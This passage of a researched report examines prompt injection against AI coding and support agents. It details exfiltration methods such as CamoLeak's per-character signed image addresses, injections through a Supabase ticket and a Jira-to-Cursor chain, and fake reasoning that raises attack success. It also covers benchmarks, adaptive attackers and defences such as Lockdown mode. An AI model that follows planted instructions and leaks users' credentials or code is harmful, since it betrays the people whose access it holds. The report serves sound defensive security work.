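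The instructions led Duo to include an image in its answer, with private source code encoded in the image's web address. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the code to the attacker's server. The user had only asked a question, and Duo had not posted anything. GitLab changed how Duo displays its answers so that they could no longer load such content from outside sites.

The attack on Duo needed no MCP server and no tool that could write data. As in Invariant's demonstration, the assistant used the access of the person asking, but the data leaked through the program that displayed its answer. Someone who checked only Duo's tools for ways to leak data would have missed this one.

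Omer Mayraz of Legit Security later found a similar leak in GitHub's Copilot Chat and named it CamoLeak. He reported it to GitHub in 2025 and published it that October, with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. He put instructions in a pull request's description as a hidden comment, which GitHub does not display on the page. Copilot still read the comment when a maintainer asked about the pull request.

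GitHub already blocked the simple version of the image trick. Its pages load outside images only through a GitHub service called Camo, which gives each image a signed address. Copilot could not put stolen text into a new address because it could not produce a valid signature.

Mayraz got around this by having GitHub create the signed addresses in advance, one for each character he might need, and including the whole list in his hidden instructions. Copilot then spelled out the private data as a sequence of tiny images, and Mayraz could read it from the order in which the requests reached his server. VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* notes that the requests passed through GitHub's own infrastructure, which helped them blend in with normal activity.

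This attack used the scheme of leaking data by choosing from a fixed list of addresses against a real product. An AWS secret access key, which gives a program access to Amazon's cloud services, has 40 characters and would take 40 images to leak. The channel is practical for short secrets such as passwords and keys, but much less suited to whole repositories, since a single source file of 20,000 characters would need 20,000 images.

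GitHub fixed CamoLeak in August 2025 by disabling all images in Copilot Chat. Planted text could still reach the model, and the model could still follow it, but it could no longer leak data through images. Users lost little because a chat about code rarely needs pictures. GitHub can't fix GitLost with as little disruption, because the workflow's purpose was to reply to issues.

### A database behind a support desk

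The agent in the Supabase case did use MCP, but it leaked a database instead of a repository. Supabase hosts databases for applications, and its MCP server lets an agent query them. In mid-2025 General Analysis, a company that tests the security of AI systems, built a customer support application on Supabase to demonstrate an attack.

Customers could open support tickets, and the application stored their messages in one database table. Another table held confidential access tokens. Row-level security, which limits the rows each user can see, kept customers and support staff from reading the tokens through the application.

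The attacker opened a ticket containing instructions for an agent. Later a developer asked Cursor, which was connected to the Supabase server, to look at recent tickets. Cursor read the attacker's message in a query result, fetched the confidential tokens and wrote them into the same ticket as a new message, which the attacker could read by reloading the page.

Row-level security did not prevent the leak because the developer's agent connected with a key that bypasses it. An agent with only the support staff's narrower permissions could have read the same message without harm. An administrator's agent is a more valuable target than a customer service agent, although both may read the same tickets.

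The sink would also be easy to overlook. Adding a row to a private database looks like an internal change, and a reviewer examining only the server would have no reason to call it public. The row became public because the application displayed that table to the customer. A person or program checking the query would have to know what the application does with each table to recognise this.

Supabase's server has a read-only mode, which would have blocked the message containing the tokens, but the agent could still have read them. If the developer had also connected a tool for fetching web pages, the attacker could have asked the agent to send the tokens out through that tool. GitLost similarly combined a read-only server with a separate means of publishing.

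### A Jira ticket that reaches Cursor

In the Jira and Cursor case, the conditions for a leak were spread across several products. Companies use Jira to track work, and many automatically copy customer requests into it. In August 2025 the security company Zenity showed that an outsider could use this automatic copying to reach a developer's coding agent.

The attacker sent a message containing hidden instructions to a company's support address. The support system turned it into a ticket, and an integration copied the ticket to Jira. A developer then asked Cursor to work on the ticket. Cursor fetched it through a Jira MCP server, followed the instructions, searched the developer's files for credentials and sent them to the attacker.

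The Jira server brought in the untrusted content but had no access to the developer's files. Cursor's built-in tools read the files and sent the credentials out. Restricting the Jira server to reading tickets would not have prevented the leak, and neither would a narrower GitHub token, because the files were already on the developer's machine.

The attacker had no account in the company's Jira. The ticket had passed through two internal systems by the time it reached Cursor, and the developer may have had no reason to think a stranger had written it. GitHub documents a similar connection for its agentic workflows, in which a new Jira ticket can start a run and pass its text to the agent. A company that closed its GitHub issues to the public could still receive an outsider's instructions this way.

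### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers staged all these leaks on systems they controlled or as part of reporting a flaw to the vendor. In September, Cross (2026) wrote in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that nobody had reported a confirmed real-world use of GitLost. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that an outsider has stolen a private repository by planting text that an agent read through MCP.

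Headlines can make the record look worse than it is. VPNCentral ran a headline saying that hackers exploited the Copilot flaw, but its article describes a researcher's work. The OECD's AI incident monitor makes a similar mistake in *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), which classifies CamoLeak as an incident in which harm was "realized, not just potential", although the press reports it draws on are about a vulnerability. A count of thefts based on such entries would wrongly include a demonstration.

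Kiteworks cites a survey in which 88% of organisations using AI agents had confirmed or suspected a security incident in the past year. The figure combines suspicion with confirmation and covers every kind of incident, so it does not show how often prompt injection leaks private repositories. Kiteworks also cites a survey in which 12% of organisations were highly confident they could prevent an attack through a non-human account. The rest may include organisations that were moderately confident, so the survey does not support Kiteworks' conclusion that they admitted they could not stop an attack like GitLost.

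There is better evidence that criminals are trying indirect prompt injection in general. In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint described ten sets of malicious instructions it had found on public web pages. This shows that people are planting such text, but not that any agent obeyed it. The compromise of Cline's releases is stronger evidence, because an attacker gained control through an agent that read public issues. The attack began in the same way as GitLost, but it targeted the software Cline distributed to its users rather than a private repository.

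The lack of confirmed thefts is only moderately reassuring, because some of these leaks would be hard to notice. GitLost leaves a public comment and a record of the workflow's run, so a victim who looks can find it. CamoLeak left only a series of image requests that resembled normal traffic. In the Supabase case, the evidence was in the support ticket, among ordinary messages. A company that later discovered criminals had its credentials might never trace the leak to an agent.

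Attackers also have simpler ways than prompt injection to get private data from GitHub. In October 2026, a campaign called Gheist used stolen access tokens to plant workflows designed to steal secrets, which did not require manipulating a model. *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the campaign targeted more than 13,500 branches and repositories, a count of attempts rather than successful thefts. GitHub holds some malicious workflows until someone approves them, but *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, 2026) reports that this protection does not apply in private repositories, where the campaign did extract secrets.

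## Whether models and filters can tell instructions from data

Even an agent that meets all three conditions leaks data only if its model follows the planted text. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never followed it in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

How far a user can rely on a model's refusals depends on why it refuses. The model may ignore an instruction because it came from a tool result, whatever the wording. Or it may have learned in training that a request to upload a password file is usually an attack. A model that relies on patterns from training will fail when an attacker phrases the request in an unfamiliar way.

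### How a model judges who is speaking

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that current models depend mostly on familiar patterns. The software around a model labels each part of the conversation with a role, such as user or tool, but the model infers the role mainly from style. A command that sounds like a user's therefore gains some of a user's authority even inside a tool result, which they call role confusion.

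To measure it, they took ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in the labels of five roles in turn: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output. The words were identical each time, so only the labels could account for differences in the model's internal activity. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the role from that activity. For a token t with internal state hₜ, the probe gives

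Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

and a similar probability for each of the other roles.

They first applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text. In a larger test, closer to an agent's situation, they put user-written text from 200 real conversations inside tool labels and tested four open-weight models. The text's Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and its score as tool output never exceeded 20%.

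A probe can show that style and labels have similar effects inside a model, but those effects might not influence what the model does, so Ye and colleagues also tested behaviour. They gave an agent a command line and a local `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and keys, then asked it to summarise a web page and warned it not to execute malicious commands in the page. They used 100 Wikipedia pages in two variants. One contained a hidden command, written as if by the user, to upload the file to a remote server. The other contained the same kind of command followed by a paragraph of fake reasoning, in the target model's style, which concluded that the upload was allowed.

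The study tested six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. The command alone succeeded on 26% of pages with gpt-oss-20b and on 0–2% with the others. Adding the fake reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70% on every model. These rates count any attempt to send the file, even if the upload failed.

Two further results make it unlikely that the fake reasoning worked simply by being persuasive. Both come from a chat test in which the attacker typed harmful requests directly. Absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When another model reworded the fake reasoning to keep the argument but remove the target model's characteristic phrasing, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

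Most injections contain no fake reasoning, so Ye and colleagues also put one fixed upload command into 212 different templates, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent followed the command 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Because the command was always the same, it cannot explain the difference. The wording of the templates could still explain part of it, because a claim to be the user might also affect a model that has correctly identified the text as part of a web page. But higher Userness predicted more success even among templates that made this claim, which weakens that explanation.

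The probes covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the theory remains untested on the largest ones. The trick may also soon stop working, since developers can train models to recognise fake reasoning. Ye and colleagues expect this to happen and attackers to switch to other phrasings.

If they are right, agents will have trouble telling instructions from data on GitHub. Even an honest issue sounds like a user's request, because its author is asking for something. Invariant's planted issue asked for a new section in a README, and a maintainer might ask the agent for that in the same way.

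### Tests on MCP servers

The simplest defence is to tell the model to be careful. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding a short safety prompt to users' requests. It tested 13 models on 245 cases built on real MCP servers, each pairing an ordinary task with one of 20 types of attack. Without the prompt, attack success rates ranged from 29.80% (Qwen3-235B) to 48.16% (o4-mini). The prompt lowered the average success rate from 39.88% to 38.65%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.29).

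This is weaker evidence about planted issues than it looks. About three quarters of the cases attack through the server, mostly through its tool descriptions. Another 12% alter the conversation inside the host, for example by rewriting what the user asked for. Those host attacks succeeded 81.94% of the time on average, and no safety prompt can help a model detect a change that isn't visible to it. The prompt did cut credential theft and two other types of attack by 11 to 22 percentage points, but in all three the malicious text was in the user's own request. For some attacks that use misleading tools, the prompt made matters worse.

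Zong and colleagues also found that models completing more tasks tended to be easier to attack (r = −0.572 between task success and resistance). They suggest that a model trained to follow instructions precisely will follow malicious ones too. Another explanation is that weak agents often fail before they reach the attack, since even the best model completed only 21.22% of the tasks.

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested whether MCP itself makes injection easier. They ran 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. They gave each model the same tools through either MCP or direct function calls, and kept the attack text and prompting the same.

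| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in a file or record | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

Maloyan and Namiot summarise these results as MCP raising attack success by 23–41%. Those figures are the percentage-point increases in the second and third rows, and they leave out the smaller increase in the first. The overall success rate doubled. In a separate comparison with the published results of earlier benchmarks, the rise was only 7 to 15 points.

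The cause of the gap is less clear than its size. Maloyan and Namiot attribute it to the way MCP lets output from several servers mix in the model's context without a record of its origin. That could explain the spread between servers when the attacker controls one of them. It explains the first row less well, because direct function calls normally put their results into the same context too. The model receives only the text that the host builds from the protocol, so the gap may reflect how the two test systems formatted that text. The effect could be much smaller with different formatting or a newer model.

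They also tried an instruction never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. With it, attacks spread from one server to another 47.2% of the time, down from 61.3%. This was a larger improvement than the general safety prompt achieved in MCP-SafetyBench, probably because the instruction named a specific action to avoid.

### Training, marking and detection

Developers have three more substantial ways to make a model or host resist injected text.

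A model's developer can train it on attacks. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to write injections, and trains its models to resist them while still completing the user's task. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time when typed into the chat, but 3.77% of the time when hidden in outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to hidden attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in the next generation, which means their success rate fell to 0.21%.

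This is a large improvement against GPT-Red. But Astra had trained against the same kind of attacker that tested it, so the result shows less about how it would respond to a different one. OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful help from a model, are better in this respect because half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

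A host can instead mark untrusted text before the model reads it, a method that Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2024 and called spotlighting. The host might put an unusual character between all the words, or encode the text, and tell the model not to follow any instructions in text of that form. The mark is on every word because labels at only the start and end of a long tool result are easy to miss. Hines and colleagues reported that the attack success rate fell from over 50% to under 2%.

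Role confusion suggests why putting a strange character between the words of a text might help, since the text then sounds less like a user. But the model must still give the mark more weight than the meaning of the sentence, and it learns to do so only through training or an instruction in the same context.

Maloyan and Namiot propose a protocol extension that marks messages with certificates and cryptographic signatures. A signature can prove that a result came from GitHub's server, but the result containing the malicious issue in Invariant's demonstration would have passed that check too. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, the extension still reduced injection through files and records from 47.8% to 18.4%. It also requires the user's permission for data to pass between servers, which may account for much of the reduction.

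A detector is a separate program that reads a tool result before the agent acts on it and flags or blocks text that looks like an injected instruction. It does not have to carry out the user's task, so its developer can tune it to treat more text as suspect than the agent does. Anthropic runs such detectors, which it calls prompt injection probes, in many of its products. They have a different purpose from the role probes that Ye and colleagues built for research.

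Legitimate GitHub issues are also full of instructions, so a detector that scans them has to check whether an instruction fits what the user asked for. Otherwise it could raise as many false alarms as the detector Hu and colleagues tried on tool descriptions.

### Current figures for known attacks

Gray Swan, a company that organises public competitions to attack AI models, built a benchmark from attacks that participants submitted. It covers coding, tool use and computer use, in which the agent operates a screen by clicking and typing. The attacks attempt harmful actions such as stealing private data, deleting files or making payments. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models and does not adapt them to the model under test.

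Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra report results on almost the same set of attacks, 1,804 in Anthropic's case and 1,810 in OpenAI's. The figures below give the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
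| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% for a single attempt. Most of the model's failures occurred in computer use, where attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts. The rate was 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, the two categories closest to an agent reading GitHub issues through MCP.

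The ranking is less reliable than the overall trend. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's injection detectors, but the figure OpenAI gives for Astra includes OpenAI's safeguards, and Anthropic says other companies' public services may include safeguards too. Models that served as targets in the competitions also tend to do worse because people wrote the attacks for them, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison. The figures for Fable 5.1 already describe an earlier version, since Anthropic released a newer model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

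The choice of test can also matter more than the choice of model. GPT-Red's hidden attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, while at least one of Gray Swan's 15 attempts succeeded 27.0% of the time. In a third test, OpenAI gave the model a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, and it followed planted posts encouraging it to disclose private information or do other improper things 52% of the time. OpenAI had repeatedly revised that test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate. Astra viewed the same board and followed none of the instructions.

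### When the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against attacks tuned to each one, rather than a fixed set. The defences included spotlighting, models trained to resist injection and separate detectors. The attacks were tuned using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for the majority of the 12. According to Ye and colleagues, who cite this work, human testers routinely reach a 100% success rate against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores.

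Anthropic calls reliance on fixed attacks a common pitfall and also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer models it had not trained on, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan then built a stronger version by training it for longer on more varied attacks.

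The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models used extended reasoning.

| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
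| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when the attacker improved, although the model and scenarios stayed the same. Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 in the first column, but the second column reverses that order. A low success rate therefore partly reflects the attacker's skill.

The detectors stopped about 80% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but only about 19% of those against Sonnet 5. They barely changed the number of scenarios in which at least one attack got through. They would therefore help a company a great deal against a single attempt, but much less against an attacker who keeps trying.

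When a safety classifier suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves cybersecurity or dangerous biology, it can pass the request to an older model. In the test with the stronger attacker, the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, and all the successful attacks were among those requests. None of the attacks worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

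This could mean that Fable 5.1 resists injection far better than its overall rate suggests, but the classifier removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, and these may have included the most effective injections. It matters little to a user which model is hijacked, because the older model acts with the same access token. The classifier, a safeguard against one kind of misuse, had passed the session to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic writes that it is working on how its classifiers interact.

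### From one attempt to a hundred

If attempts are independent, a 1% success rate per attempt gives about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100. Real attempts are rarely independent, and the true figure may be lower. A 1% average could come from an agent that follows injected instructions 1% of the time in every situation, or from 100 different agents, of which one always follows them and 99 never do. In the second case, 100 attempts against a randomly chosen agent still have only a 1% chance of success, because repeating the attack on the same agent doesn't change the result.

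VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model was operating a screen without safeguards. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78% after eight attempts, but it took until the 200th to reach 78.6%. That percentage equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, the attacker probably succeeded in 11 and failed every time in the other three. In coding, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts.

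The first Shade attacker gives a similar result against Fable 5.1 with detectors on. It succeeded in 2.05% of attempts. If those attempts were independent, it would have broken about 98% of scenarios within 200 attempts, but it broke 18 of 40, or 45%.

The true figure can also be higher than 63%, because attackers learn from failure, as Levi did when rewording the GitLost issue. If an attacker's chance of success per attempt starts at 1% and doubles after 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises from 63% to 78%.

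Whether agents fail independently matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which victim is caught. If a planted text has a 1% chance of working on each of 1,000 agents, the expected number of successes is ten either way. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, and someone could similarly post the same issue on a thousand public repositories.

### Is the remaining risk acceptable?

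There is a reasonable case that models and filters will soon be able to tell instructions from data. OpenAI's attack success rate across 15 known attacks fell from 27.0% to 8.5% between two models, and Anthropic's fell from 6.5% to 1.0%. In tool use, none of the fixed attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Anthropic says the Shade test deliberately favors the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the system they are targeting and are more likely to be caught if they try repeatedly. In a browser test with 1,100 attempts, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded with its full set of safeguards, which also includes a check on the agent's actions.

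Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a private repository through MCP prompt injection, while criminals already steal access tokens in simpler ways. Companies also let employees read email from strangers, even though some employees will fall for fraudulent messages. A company that required an agent to resist every injection would be holding it to a stricter standard than anything else the company uses.

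The comparison with employees is imperfect because a fraudulent email that deceives one employee may not deceive the next, whereas thousands of agents may run on the same model and respond to the same text in much the same way. Attackers can also reuse a successful injection. Anthropic's browser test used attacks first developed against the older Opus 4.7, and 2.64% of attempts still worked on Fable 5.1 without safeguards.

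On GitHub, the attacker may also know more than Anthropic assumes. Anyone can normally read the workflow files in a public repository, and the workflow file in GitLost named the model and listed the workflow's triggers and permissions. An outsider could build a copy of that system and practise on it without the owner seeing the failed attempts. Anyone can also test against GitHub's MCP server.

Falling rates still reduce the number of leaks if attackers and their opportunities stay the same. A developer who reads each proposed action, and whose private repositories contain little of value, could sensibly accept the risk with one of the better current models. The risk is much harder to justify for an unattended workflow that strangers can trigger and that holds a token for every private repository in an organisation, because the attacker can try repeatedly and one success may expose everything.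 Designs that assume the model will sometimes obey the attacker suit such a workflow better, since their protection does not depend on whether the last benchmark used strong enough attacks.

Better resistance to injection would not end leaks, because agents can also leak data by mistake. OpenAI also tested Astra for such mistakes, using office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Under the default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask for approval, Astra sent data where it should not have gone in 4.5% of the data-exfiltration tests, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

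## Limiting what the agent can read

A planted instruction can make an agent leak private data only if the agent can read both the instruction and the data. Some defences therefore keep private data away from an agent that reads strangers' text, while others keep strangers' text away from an agent that can read private data. Both work even when the model fails to recognise an attack, but they also withhold information that the agent needs for some tasks.

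### Tokens for single repositories

The simplest way to protect `client-billing` is to give the agent a fine-grained token that covers only `garden-planner`. GitHub checks the token on every request, so nothing written in an issue can expand the agent's access. A token restricted to `pacman` would have stopped the May 2025 leak.

In the README for its MCP server, GitHub advises users to grant only the scopes they need and to use different tokens for different projects. This advice gives little protection against the attack when the tokens are classic ones, because many of the server's tools, even those for starring a repository or searching for users, require the broad `repo` scope. Two classic tokens for two projects would therefore normally reach the same private repositories.

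GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent that runs on GitHub's machines, has a narrower default. It connects to GitHub's MCP server with a token that can only read the current repository, though users can substitute a broader one.

A token for one public repository can still expose private data. GitHub's server has optional tools for reading code scanning alerts, which may describe unfixed security flaws. Outsiders cannot see these alerts even when the code is public, so an injected agent with access only to `garden-planner` could still publish details that help an attacker. The developer can prevent this by leaving those tools off. Since December 2025, GitHub has also let users enable individual tools, such as `get_file_contents` and `pull_request_read`, without the other 25 in the same groups. A narrow token is still necessary, because `get_file_contents` works on any repository the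 token covers.

A narrow token also prevents the agent from doing work that spans repositories. If the developer fixed a date error in `client-billing` last year and wants the same fix in `garden-planner`, the agent cannot look up the old fix. The developer then has to find it by hand or issue a broader token, which they may never narrow again.

### One repository per session

Invariant Labs considered token permissions too rigid and proposed a rule that takes effect while the agent runs. The agent keeps its broad token but may work on only one repository per session. The rule looks at pairs of tool calls, one earlier and one later, and applies only to tools that act on repositories. If oᵢ and rᵢ are the owner and repository named in call i, the rule is

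block call j if (oᵢ, rᵢ) ≠ (oⱼ, rⱼ) for some earlier call i

The check compares owners as well as names because two accounts can each have a repository called `pacman`. In effect, the agent's first call sets the repository for the rest of the session. When GitHub is the agent's only source of outside text, the agent can read a planted issue only after making that call, so the issue can't influence which repository is set.

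In the May 2025 session, the rule would have worked as follows.

| Call | Outcome under the rule |
|---|---|
| List the issues in `pacman` | Allowed, and the session is now limited to `pacman` |
| Read a README in a private repository | Blocked, because the repository differs |
| Commit to `pacman` and open a pull request | Allowed, but the agent has no private README to copy from |

The rule would have kept the salary and the moving plan private, but it might not have protected the names of the private projects. In the June 2026 version of GitHub's server, `search_repositories` takes a free-text query and has no separate fields for owner and repository, so the rule has nothing to compare. An injected agent could search for everything that `ukend0464` owns, find Jupiter Star in the results and mention it in a pull request to `pacman`. The code search tool also takes any repository name as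 part of the query. To work, the rule has to block these searches or interpret their queries.

Like the narrow token, the rule stops the agent from copying last year's fix out of `client-billing`. It also blocks some harmless work. Suppose `rivera` has two public repositories and three private ones. Of the ten possible pairs, six combine a public repository with a private one. The rule forbids all ten, even though an agent limited to two private repositories has no public one to write to. A looser rule could forbid only the six mixed pairs, but the date fix needs one of them.

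The developer could open a second session, read the old fix there and paste it into the first. This is safer than letting the agent fetch it, because a person chooses what to copy. But the pasted code is then in the same context as any planted issue, and the rule doesn't stop the agent from publishing it.

The rule also does not stop a leak that involves only one repository. If a company forwards customers' emails into issues in `client-billing`, an attacker can email instructions for the agent. The agent reads the issue and some billing code, both in `client-billing`, and then sends the code out through a web request, so it names only one repository. The rule would not have stopped the Jira attack on Cursor either, since the stolen credentials were in files on the developer's machine. It can also fail in an agentic workflow if the issue's text arrives in the prompt and a separate component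 sends the reply, as may have happened in GitLost, because the private read could then be the only call that names a repository.

### What counts as a session

Enforcing Invariant's rule requires a way to identify which calls belong together. MCP used to have its own sessions, identified by an `Mcp-Session-Id` header, but they seldom corresponded to a conversation. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until they closed.

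The rule works poorly under either arrangement. If every session contains only one call, no session can contain two repositories, so the rule never blocks anything. If a session lasts as long as the application is open, a developer who looks at `garden-planner` in the morning cannot use the agent on `client-billing` in the afternoon, even in a new conversation.

The July 2026 revision removed these sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). GitHub (2026) adopted the change a few days early and deleted the session database that its server had consulted on every call. Most servers made little use of sessions. Alexander cites an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers in which 90% did not use the session identifier in their own code.

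The one-repository rule now has to treat each conversation as a session, and the host is the program that runs the conversation. A security gateway between the host and server receives separate requests with the same user's credentials. If it grouped them by user, two simultaneous conversations would block each other. It could instead group them by a conversation identifier if the host supplied it. If the model supplied the identifier, an injected instruction could tell the model to use a new one.

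Even the host can miss private data that enters an agent's context. Some hosts let an agent delegate work to subagents, each with its own context. If a subagent reads `client-billing` and returns a summary, the main agent has private data in its context but has made calls only to `garden-planner`. The same can happen when a host shortens a long conversation by replacing old tool results with a summary. The host therefore has to keep its record of which repositories were read for as long as text from them remains in any context, and pass the record along with the text.

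### State handles in the conversation

Some servers still need to keep information between calls. Alexander recommends that they give the model an identifier, called a handle. In his example, a shopping server creates a basket and returns a `basket_id`, which the model includes whenever it adds an item. GitHub's pull request numbers already work this way.

A session identifier travelled in a header that the model did not see, but a handle is part of the conversation. Kale (2026) warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that attackers can use prompt injection to plant or read handles, for example through a malicious Jira ticket. Backslash Security expects handle hijacking to replace session hijacking. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the internet security company Akamai add in *The New MCP Specification* that an attacker might guess or alter an identifier to reach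 another user's data. They describe this as a risk in badly built servers and do not report an actual attack.

Kale's headline is accurate only for a server that accepts a handle from anyone who has it. Alexander advises servers with logins to check both the handle and the user's identity on every call. An attacker who learns that `client-billing` has a pull request numbered 12 still can't read it without a GitHub token that has access to that repository. A server without logins has no identity to check, so Alexander recommends handles with at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. He notes that the old sessions had the same weakness, because MCP's Python development kit accepted a session identifier without checking that it belonged to the user who presented it.

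Planted handles are harder to defend against, because the victim's own agent uses them. Suppose an attacker creates a shared notebook, opens it to everyone and puts its handle in an issue. An agent that follows the injected instructions writes private notes into the notebook. The server checks the agent's identity and correctly finds that the user may write there. The identity check protects other people's data from a stolen handle, but here the data belongs to the user and the attacker owns the notebook. The attacker could have done the same before the revision by naming a public repository.

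### Removing hidden text

The sanitisation GitHub introduced in December 2025 removes hidden text from issues and pull requests. Its main benefit is that the maintainer and the model read nearly the same text. Without it, a maintainer could read an issue carefully, find nothing wrong and hand it to an agent without seeing the instructions hidden in it.

Sanitisation rarely interferes with useful work, though an agent might occasionally misunderstand a bug report about invisible characters. This is probably why GitHub could turn it on for everyone. But the filter doesn't remove visible instructions, such as Invariant's. GitHub's announcement also mentions only issues and pull requests, so the server may not clean a README or source file in the same way.

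### Lockdown mode

GitHub's optional Lockdown mode, also from December 2025, checks whether the author of each item in a public repository has push access. If the author of an issue or pull request doesn't, the call that reads it returns an error. When the agent reads the comments on an issue or pull request, or a pull request's reviews, the server returns only those written by people with push access.

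This would stop the agent from opening the planted issue in `pacman` with `issue_read`. The server's June 2026 documentation still does not name `list_issues` among the affected tools, so the agent may be able to read the issue with that tool instead.

The check also depends on the repository. An attacker can't push to `garden-planner` but can push to their own repositories. If the developer asks the agent to investigate an unfamiliar library whose repository the attacker runs, the attacker's issues pass the check. Private repositories are exempt, so a customer's email that a support system copied into `client-billing` passes too.

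The first serious fault in Lockdown mode made it block too much. In *Lockdown mode doesn't work from GitHub Actions GITHUB_TOKEN or other S2S tokens*, dsyme reported that version 0.32.0 hid all public content from the agent, whoever wrote it, when the agent used the standard token of a GitHub Actions job. The same happened with many tokens belonging to GitHub Apps, which are integrations that act under their own identity. The server checked each author against the repository's list of collaborators, but GitHub gives that list only to tokens with sufficient access. For other tokens, it returned an empty list without an error, so the server treated everyone as an outsider, including the maintainers. dsyme called the mode "completely unusable" for automated workflows.

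In April, *Fix lockdown mode permission check* (kerobbi, 2026) proposed asking GitHub about one author at a time, using a request that was supposed to work with any valid token. The server would still withhold the text if the request failed. The security company Aikido lists the fault as fixed in version 1.0.3 and says it could have let malicious users bypass the filter. dsyme and kerobbi say instead that the filter blocked text it should have let through. Their account is more convincing because it explains how the empty list led to the blocking, while Aikido gives no example of a bypass.

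The new check can also fail. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports an August attempt to read two issues in GitHub's public repository for the server. An outsider had written one, and someone who appeared to have push access had written the other. Lockdown mode withheld both because GitHub would not let the tester's token look up either author's permissions. The test was small, but the error messages identify the cause. A developer with a similar token would have to turn Lockdown mode off before the agent could check whether a library's maintainers have acknowledged a bug.

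CVE-2026-48529 was more dangerous because it could make the server treat a stranger as trusted. It affected servers shared by several people, a setup GitHub had promoted to companies in January. According to the US National Vulnerability Database, versions from 0.22.0 until 1.1.2 used the first user's GitHub connection for everyone's Lockdown checks.

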